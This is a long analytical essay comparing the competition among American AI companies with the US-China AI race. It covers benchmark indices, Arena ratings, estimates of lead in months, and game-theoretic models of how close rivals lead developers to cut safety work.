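# Which AI race is closer: American companies against each other, or the United States against China?

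## The two races and who is in them

Two races to build more capable artificial intelligence are under way at once. In one, a few American companies compete to build and sell the strongest general-purpose models. In the other, the United States competes with China, and governments take part alongside companies. US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, while Chinese leaders call for faster development and technological self-reliance. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes both countries racing ahead even as their officials voice fears about the technology.

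Researchers who study these races worry mainly about safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study of competing AI firms, cites earlier work on how developers can sacrifice safety because they want to finish first. Which of the two races should cause more concern depends on who is competing, how close together they are and what they would give up to win.

### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

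An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on huge amounts of text, code and images. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level.

Outsiders see only part of the frontier, because companies often run a model internally for some time before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this delay by assuming that a firm's internal progress becomes visible to others, and begins to produce profit and risk, only after a lag. Nearly all comparisons between developers are therefore based on their public models.

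Developers release models in two main ways. The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights, or trained parameters, on their own servers and sell access. Other models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, run them and build on them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how these models compare with closed ones. A closed model can later become open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It met that deadline. A developer cannot reverse such a release, because it cannot recall copies that other people hold.

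Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, has 132 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model passes a task if the people who maintain the project would accept its change, and it scores zero on the task if the change fails any essential check. The benchmark's makers keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran the benchmark in October, and the best model scored 46%.

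Each benchmark covers one kind of work, so testers combine several into an index. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine, giving equal weight to office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine, and five other models, including one from Meta and one from Moonshot, led the other six between them.

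Rankings therefore depend heavily on the choice of tests. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with harder tests, and American models held at least the first six places. High scores can also be a poor guide to practical usefulness. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own daily work to six leading models, including the top two on its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

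### The American companies

Gul (2026) judges in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that three companies do most of the competing at the frontier of American AI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes the Claude models. Google, which can fund AI from its advertising business, makes Gemini. In mid-November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. The next day, Google announced another model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

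Claude Fable 5.2 has the best claim to be the strongest publicly available American model in December 2026. It led all closed models on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

Two more companies move in and out of the leading group. xAI, founded by Elon Musk and listed in some rankings as SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked xAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic, but by late October newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had passed it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models, one of which scored highest in October on a benchmark of work with complex documents. Many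 observers thought Google had dropped out of contention until it released Gemini 4 Argon in October, according to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

### The Chinese companies

China has far more companies that can build competitive models, and they come from less predictable places. Five matter most here.

- **Moonshot AI**, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after several American releases.
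- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- **DeepSeek** grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Its R1 model of January 2025 cost less than similar American models and set off a fall of about $1 trillion in the value of US technology shares.
- **Z.ai**, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and released two notable versions in the summer of 2026.
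- **ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, is best known in AI for its video generator Seedance.

Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and dozens of others are behind them. Gul cites the example of Meituan, a food-delivery company that in June 2026 released a model trained without any chips from Nvidia, the American firm whose processors most of the industry uses. Gul considers this breadth a strength because a failure at one or two companies would not take China out of the race.

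China's strongest public model in December 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. It led every other open-weight model, Chinese or American, in Raschka's 3 December comparison. Raschka compared only open-weight models with the American leaders, so a stronger Chinese model with private weights would not appear.

### What they compete for

The companies compete most visibly for customers. On 9 November, Anthropic lowered the price of its top model to $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a user sends and $40 per million that the model returns (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, a fifth below those of its predecessor. Moonshot charges a quarter as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

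Training frontier models takes a great deal of money, and a company that seems to be falling behind has a harder time raising it. Few researchers have trained the largest models, and those who have can take their knowledge to a competitor. A reputation for being at the frontier helps a company raise money and keep these researchers, which helps it stay there.

Governments have their own reasons to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which treats AI as a national security problem, argues that each state must rely on its own strength because no authority stands above states. AI could add to that strength economically, by automating labour, and militarily. On this account, a state with no wish to dominate may still race because it fears what a stronger rival might do. Commercial and military uses of AI are hard to separate. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin,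 named Claude and GPT, both on general sale, as examples of AI that makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

The last prize is AI that can do AI research. If models could improve models, each advance would help produce the next one faster, and a small lead might grow into one that no rival could close. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Kan and colleagues count it among the eleven domains where they expect frontier models to be most valuable. A company that comes second here may get no second attempt, whereas it could win back customers it lost this year.

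The two countries may have different priorities. American companies aim openly at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, while China puts more weight on practical uses and on spreading them through its economy, as Gul describes it. If so, a Chinese model that comes close to an American one on a benchmark does not show whether its maker has the same goal, since a model that is good at practical work may also be good at research.

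### How the races fit together

The race between American companies takes place inside the race between the United States and China. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, but both belong to the American side of the contest with China. Moonshot is in the same position as a rival of DeepSeek and Alibaba on the Chinese side. According to Gul, Chinese companies compete with each other as fiercely as they do with foreign ones, so China has a domestic race too. This comparison covers only the American one.

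In the race between the United States and China, each country's position is that of its best developer. A company can therefore fall behind its domestic rivals without changing its country's position. If Anthropic fell behind OpenAI, Anthropic's owners would care a great deal, but the gap between the best American and Chinese models might hardly change.

The two races are harder to separate in public argument, because companies can cite competition with China when they want something from the US government. Before his 2018 testimony to the US Senate, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook prepared to argue that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects this and later examples, including AI companies that asked the government for relief from regulation and offered voluntary cooperation in return. Such statements are weak evidence about which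 rival a company fears, because a company worried only about its American competitors would still have reason to talk about China.

Some researchers consider domestic competition dangerous in itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that competition among a country's own AI projects could lead to catastrophe. It lists measures a single government could take against this, such as inspections, safety standards for every developer, central control over computing power, or a limit on the number of firms.

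### Corner-cutting, and two separate questions

Corner-cutting means giving up safety work to move faster. Speeding up in other ways, such as buying more chips or hiring more engineers, does not count, and neither does dropping a test that no longer reveals anything.

AI companies now do a fair amount of safety work that they could give up to move faster. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had written frameworks setting out the tests and safeguards they intend to apply as their models become more capable, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These are statements of intent, and a company under pressure may revise them. Testing time is the simplest thing to cut. Before a release, staff and outside experts look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and a company in a hurry can give them days instead of the weeks they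 asked for.

Anthropic's latest models are an example of both safeguards and staged release. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply to use it for beneficial work in those fields and are approved. Building the safeguards and checking the applicants take effort that Anthropic could have avoided by releasing one version to everybody.

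A developer can also become less willing to hold back a model or stop training when tests turn up something alarming. This is the hardest kind of corner-cutting to observe, because nobody outside the company knows when it has decided against a pause. She remarks that in the autumn of 2026 the three leading American companies all called for slowing frontier AI while taking turns releasing the best model in the world.

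Comparing the races raises two questions. The first is which race is closer, measured by the number of months between the leader and its nearest rival. Published estimates of China's lag range from weeks, in the commentary that Gul describes, to nine months, which Ahmed (2026) gives as an upper limit in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The second question is which race is more dangerous, and it may not be the closer one. Suppose a baker has a competitor next door who opens ten minutes after her each morning, and a supermarket chain plans to open across the street next year. The neighbour is the closer rival, but the baker would lose only a morning's customers to the neighbour, while she could lose her shop to the supermarket. The supermarket may be what persuades her to stop cleaning the ovens every week, but it could also be the neighbour, who already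 competes with her every day. To find out, we would need to know what she could lose to each rival and what she has already stopped doing.

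## How a close rival changes the choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model that links a close rival to less safety. *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016, and later researchers have mostly extended the model or disputed its assumptions.

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the losers' safety levels make no difference.

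Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not care which team succeeds, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### One leader and one follower

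Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by a distance *D* and chooses safety *s*. To win, the follower must make up the whole distance by taking fewer precautions, so it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*. Since the follower values success at 1, its expected gain is also about *s* − *D*.

If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. On average that comes to *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader is therefore worthwhile when

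*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader that wants to stay ahead cannot choose more safety than *D*/*e*. It has no reason to choose less, because that would only make a disaster more likely. It therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Leader's distance ahead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
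|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, a follower that undercuts the leader can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it doesn't, it can expect 0.4 × 0.75, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader chose any higher level of safety, it would lose the race. The follower loses in all four rows, but it makes the leader less safe just by being near enough to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such a point gradually, with one trimming its precautions a little, the other responding, and so on.

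The model measures *D* on the same scale as capability and safety, not in months. On that scale, 1 is the capability a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If a developer could save ten months by dropping all safety work, a one-month lead would be roughly 0.1 and a five-month lead 0.5. If it could save only two months, a five-month lead would be 2.5, and the leader could take every precaution and still stay ahead, even against its worst enemy. We therefore learn little from a lead in months unless we also know how many months safety work adds.

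It also matters whose enmity we measure. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same value, but the *e* in the derivation belongs to the follower, who is deciding whether to undercut. The leader's enmity toward the follower does not enter the derivation. If an American company leads and a Chinese company follows, *e* measures how bad an American success would look from China.

### More rivals

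Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking. When all capabilities are public, only the two best teams affect the outcome, and extra teams add danger because they tend to make the second-best team better. The average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

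If µ is 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas in the paper give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 42% and 67%, so here five moderately hostile teams are about as dangerous as two very hostile ones. A sixth team that turned out to be far behind the others would change nothing. China's many AI companies therefore matter here only to the extent that they make a strong challenger more likely.

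*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies another way that having more firms raises the risk. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. This raises the risk even if no firm can see how close its rivals are.

They also identify a critical number of firms. A firm expects to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence when there are fewer firms than this, but above that number the technology becomes so dangerous that firms expect a loss and still keep racing. In UChicago Harris (2026), the university's own account of the research, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same cutoff determines whether giving each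 firm more resources makes the race safer. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources to increase safety as well as speed, but when there are many, extra resources add to the risk.

In the model, a firm can calm the race somewhat on its own. If it convinces its rivals that it will go slower and invest more in safety, they should slow down too. Other models give less reason for hope. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for example, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

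### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everybody's. A developer could be in the first position even if it knows its staff and budget well, because it may not know how hard the remaining problems are.

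For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 42% |

In both columns, safety is highest when teams know nothing about their position in the race. These teams can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and it usually wouldn't, so they have little reason to make one. A team that knows a rival is right behind it can see how a small cut would affect the result, which gives it more reason to cut.

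The other two cases swap order between the columns. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. This becomes unlikely very quickly as µ grows, and even faster with more teams, so adding teams can reduce the risk in this case when capability matters a lot. When everything is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, which remains fairly common as µ grows.

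Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that these results depend on the original model's extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Real research involves luck, so a developer that is slightly ahead may still lose. They therefore make victory a matter of chance and vary how much a small advantage improves the odds, which they call the decisiveness of the race.

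In an earlier version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, two developers may cut corners if they learn that they are close, or feel less pressure to do so if they learn that they are far apart. When races are highly decisive, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When races are moderately decisive, public knowledge is often safer. The published version keeps both effects and concludes that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

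This objection seems right for most of the current competition, where a company that is a few weeks late still finds customers. It would be weaker in a race to build AI that improves itself, if a small lead in that race decided the outcome.

### Followers who give up

In older research on patents, a follower can also quit. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can be enough to end a race. They consider two firms paying for research toward a patent that is worth enough to support one firm's research but not both. A firm's chance of a discovery at any moment grows with its experience, and the firm that started first always has more.

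If both firms keep going, the earlier one will be the first to reach the point where it can expect to cover its remaining costs even against a rival. The later firm would still expect a loss then, so it would have to stop. Because both firms can foresee this, the later one drops out at the beginning, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, that is, overtake it in expected progress rather than just get lucky at the end. In a second version of the model, the firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one, and the follower may make that invention first. In a third, each firm sees its rival's spending only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Firms then compete hard when they are nearly even, and the follower quits if it falls far enough behind.

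Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about technical progress, and in that model the rival matters throughout. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same pattern in a two-stage race. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, saw similar behavior in the laboratory, where volunteers paired in patent races put in the most effort when they were tied.

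If extra effort comes at the expense of safety, these findings support Armstrong and colleagues on close races. They conflict with the Armstrong model when the follower is further behind. In that model, a follower can stay in the race without spending anything, so it threatens the leader for as long as it could win by taking enough risk. A follower in a patent race has to keep spending money to stay in, and once it quits, the leader can slow down.

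AI companies also have enormous costs, but they differ from firms in a patent race in two ways. A company in second or third place can sell its models while it tries to catch up, whereas a patent rewards only the winner. AI companies also often overtake each other, as the changes in the rankings during 2026 show. A government has even less reason than a company to quit an unprofitable race. The early exits that patent-race models predict are therefore a poor guide to either race as it stands, although they may describe what happens to a company on the edge of the leading group when its investors lose patience.

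In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for such effects in real industries, using the patents that British firms obtained in the United States. They found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. Their explanation is that neck-and-neck firms innovate more when competition increases, because they want to escape it, while firms that have fallen behind innovate less, because competition reduces what they could earn by catching up.

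The study examines how strongly firms compete to sell their products, which is different from how far apart their technologies are, and it does not measure safety. But it suggests that the same increase in competition can speed up evenly matched developers and discourage one that is far behind. A price war, for example, might make OpenAI and Anthropic work faster and lead a smaller laboratory to stop developing frontier models.

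### Followers who gamble

A follower that is losing may also take a desperate risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a draft model of two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage. The states learn about a technology in three steps. At each point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Until a state has fully mastered the technology, the most powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster.

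Whether a close race is safer than an uneven one depends on the enmity between the states multiplied by the chance that the follower's inferior technology settles the race when the follower tries it. If this product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. If it is somewhat higher, the follower holds back while it is behind but deploys once it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If it is high, the follower deploys at once, before it understands the technology, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

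In one example, a follower has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its best technology. Once it has caught up, it can deploy something just as powerful with only a 1% chance of disaster, because it knows more. Catching up makes the follower safer, and it may also reassure a leader that had been hurrying to finish before its rival did something reckless. But the danger is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that even recklessness would not help it.

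*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) presents a general model of contests with the same middle region, where a follower that is not too far behind stays in the contest and relies on risky moves. Some early evidence from people is consistent with this, since players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

This is the most serious disagreement with the Armstrong model for comparing the two races. If followers gamble, a gap of several months between the United States and China could be more dangerous than a gap of weeks between two American companies, even though the leader feels less pressure. The models differ because they make different assumptions about luck and who can do harm. In the Armstrong model, a follower with a lower score never wins or causes a disaster, while Stafford and colleagues allow it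 to do both. Emery and colleagues also let the loser cause harm, and in their model the danger grows with the loser's share of responsibility for safety. Losers tend to cut more corners on safety than winners, and when safety depends on everyone, each side is tempted to leave the work to the other.

With advanced AI, the winner's system is probably not the only dangerous one. Several companies already have models that can find weaknesses in software, and the second-best of these can do damage too. But Stafford and colleagues consider a state that deploys a weapon to gain a decisive advantage. A company that rushes out a slightly weaker chatbot has no comparable chance of winning outright, so their result applies better to governments than to most commercial releases.

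In their model, safety research can increase the danger. When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, there is an outcome in which neither side uses it before mastering it. If research lowers that chance below about 17%, both sides use it at every stage, and the total risk can rise. In such a case, safety research reliably reduces the danger only if it makes each use much safer.

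### Rivals who would both like to stop

In all these models, a developer chooses how much risk to take on the way to a finishing line. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no finishing line and instead examines when two firms will stop. Both firms advance at the same speed and earn more when they are ahead of their rival. The more advanced technology creates a continuing risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, and this risk ends only when both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the two players could also be countries, such as the United States and China.

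If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would go if it assumed its rival's technology would stay fixed. This upper limit depends on how much a firm gains from a further step when the two are level. In the main example, the firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if they always split the prize evenly. If the split depends moderately on who is ahead, the limit rises to about 3.5, and the disaster rate at which the firms are willing to stop rises from 0.3 to 0.8 per unit of time.

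The outcome is much worse if each firm is slow to learn whether the other has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger continues too. If this delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until a disaster happens becomes a stable outcome. Faster monitoring ends the race, though not immediately, because each firm prefers to wait until it is sure that the other has stopped.

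Distrust has a similar effect. If each firm thinks the other is fairly likely never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are reasonable. With more trust, the firms may stop at once, but they may also still race to disaster. They can be fairly confident of stopping only when trust is high.

A similar problem may already exist. Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

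This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge is dangerous, because the two models concern knowledge of different things. In the Armstrong model, a team learns how capable its rival is and can conclude that cutting corners would be to its advantage. Fudenberg and Koh instead model a firm that learns whether its rival has stopped, and so can learn that it is safe to stop too. Inspectors who could confirm that a training run had ended without revealing how good the AI model was would provide only the second kind of knowledge.

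Competition can also slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. A large advantage from being first makes them deploy too early, especially if their systems are technically alike. But a firm may also wait for its rival to deploy first, so that it can learn from what happens. The pressure to deploy early seems more important in the present race, where the leading companies often release models within weeks of each other.

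### What a comparison of the two races needs

The models disagree about much, but the same five factors repeatedly determine how much safety developers keep. The first is the distance between the leader and its nearest rival. The second is how much time a developer gains by dropping safety, which is needed to judge whether a lead of a given number of months is large or small. The third is enmity, which matters in almost every model that includes it, with the follower's enmity mattering most. The fourth is the number of rivals, which matters mainly when the extra ones are strong enough to challenge the leader or draw resources away from safety. The fifth is information about how capable a rival is and whether it is still racing.

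The two races also have the same leader, since the best American company is ahead of both its American rivals and China. Armstrong and colleagues do not cover this case, because their model gives every team the same enmity, but their reasoning extends to it. The leader has to keep its safety at or below *D*/*e*, the ratio of distance to enmity, for every rival, so the rival with the smallest ratio sets the limit.

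Suppose that dropping all safety work would save ten months. An American rival is two months behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is eight months behind with an enmity of 1. The American rival's ratio is 0.2/0.2, or 1, so the leader could choose complete safety if this were its only rival. The Chinese rival's ratio is 0.8/1, so it lowers the leader's safety to 0.8 even though it is four times further behind. If the American rival's enmity were 0.5, its ratio would be 0.4, and it would determine the leader's safety instead. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how hostile the real rivals are. In this model, the closer race is more dangerous unless the more distant rival's enmity is greater by a larger factor than its distance.

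## Turning test scores into months of lead

Calculating a lead in months from test scores requires choosing two developers, a score to compare them by, a date for each model, and whether to measure the gap backwards or forwards in time. These choices greatly affect the result. For example, in July 2026 the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind the best American models on one index and about six months behind on another.

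### Choosing the developers

The usual comparison between the countries is the best American model against the best Chinese one. For the American race, the comparison is between the leading company and the American company with the next-best model. Including the third, fourth and fifth companies would show how close the American group is as a whole, and might lead to a very different conclusion.

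A company's newest model is not always its best, because companies release small, cheap models between their flagships. A low score for one of these smaller models is weak evidence of the company's progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method for combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that each model has one hidden ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

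According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should achieve this score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capabilities.

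Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit the observed scores. If an old model and a new one have no test in common, a third model that shares one test with each of them can link the two tests, which puts all three models on the same scale.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 155 leads GPT-5 by a quarter of the gap between those two. Every other model gets a score and a 90% interval. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because results near 0% or 100% carry little information.

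Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting models and found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, gaining one point takes about 26 days.

The ECI's main weakness is that it assumes each model has one hidden ability. A model that is excellent at coding but mediocre elsewhere gets a middling score, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may rank low despite being very capable in their field. This matters if the race depends on one field, such as AI research.

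### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index itself. The ECI instead uses the pattern of results to estimate how much each benchmark reveals, and it can include models that have taken different tests. scaling01 objects that tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July, and that the index doesn't account for how hard each test is. He treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability.

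This seems right for judging who is closest to a major advance. But usefulness is much of what customers pay for, so the Artificial Analysis index may be a better guide to commercial pressure. A company can lose customers to a model that is no better at advanced mathematics but is quicker at fixing a website.

The choice of index made a large difference for Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. On the ECI, the same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months.

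### Arena ratings

Arena is a website that shows visitors two answers to the same request without naming the models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. As in chess, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. Under the usual chess formula, and leaving ties aside, a model that is *d* points ahead should win this share of the votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

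Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used Arena scores to compare the two countries. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The report describes this 39-point difference as a 2.7% lead and concludes that the performance gap has effectively closed.

The percentage is misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the lead would become 8.4% even though no votes had changed. A more useful figure is the American model's expected share of the votes, which is about 56% according to the formula.

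The same calculation works for the other companies in the report. The last column shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 should beat each company's best model.

| Company | Rating, March 2026 | Votes for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| ByteDance | 1,464 | 56% |
| Z.ai | 1,454 | 57% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
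| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 72% |

Even an edge as small as a 56% share can take months to gain. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, China's 39-point gap amounts to about five months, OpenAI's 22-point gap to three, and xAI's 8-point gap to one. These figures are rough, because ratings jump with each release and early 2025 may have been unusually slow or fast, but a five-month gap is hard to call closed.

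Arena also measures something different from the ECI. Voters pick the answer they prefer, so clear writing and attractive formatting can raise a model's score, while an error that only an expert would spot may not lower it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July, Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. Kimi K3's win is compatible with its lag of about five months on the ECI if Moonshot is better at web pages than at most other things.

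### Choosing the date

Most comparisons use a model's public release date. For a race to automate AI research, though, the important date is when the company's own staff could first use it, which can be months earlier.

Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though scaling01 notes that it may not have been the final version. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April for a limited group of organisations, and released the related Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. The delay between first internal use and general release was up to three and a half months.

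Which of the two leading American companies is ahead depends on the date we use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI score of about 161, on 23 April. If we count from general release, OpenAI reached that level 47 days before Anthropic. But scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview also scored about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166, and if we count from its limited launch, Anthropic was 16 days ahead. Using 24 February for Anthropic would unfairly favour it unless we also had the day OpenAI's staff first used GPT-5.5 Pro.

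Safety work also affects release dates. A company that tests a finished model for two months appears two months slower than one that releases immediately, even if both finished training on the same day. scaling01 thinks that more thorough testing by American companies could hide about another month of their lead over Chinese ones. The figure is a guess, but it is plausible that testing hides some of the lead. This makes corner-cutting hard to study with these measures, because a follower that gives up safety work looks closer whether or not its technology has improved.

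### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. If both developers advance at the same steady speed, the two gaps are equal. They differ when one developer is speeding up or has just made a large jump.

A leader deciding whether it has time for two more months of tests needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long it has before a rival draws level. But this gap has to be forecast, so published estimates are usually backward-looking.

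A completed gap can be assigned to the date the leader reached a level or the date the follower matched it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of its scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. That delay was the forward-looking gap in September and the backward-looking gap in January. An average of completed gaps also leaves out levels the follower has not yet reached, some of which may take the longest to match.

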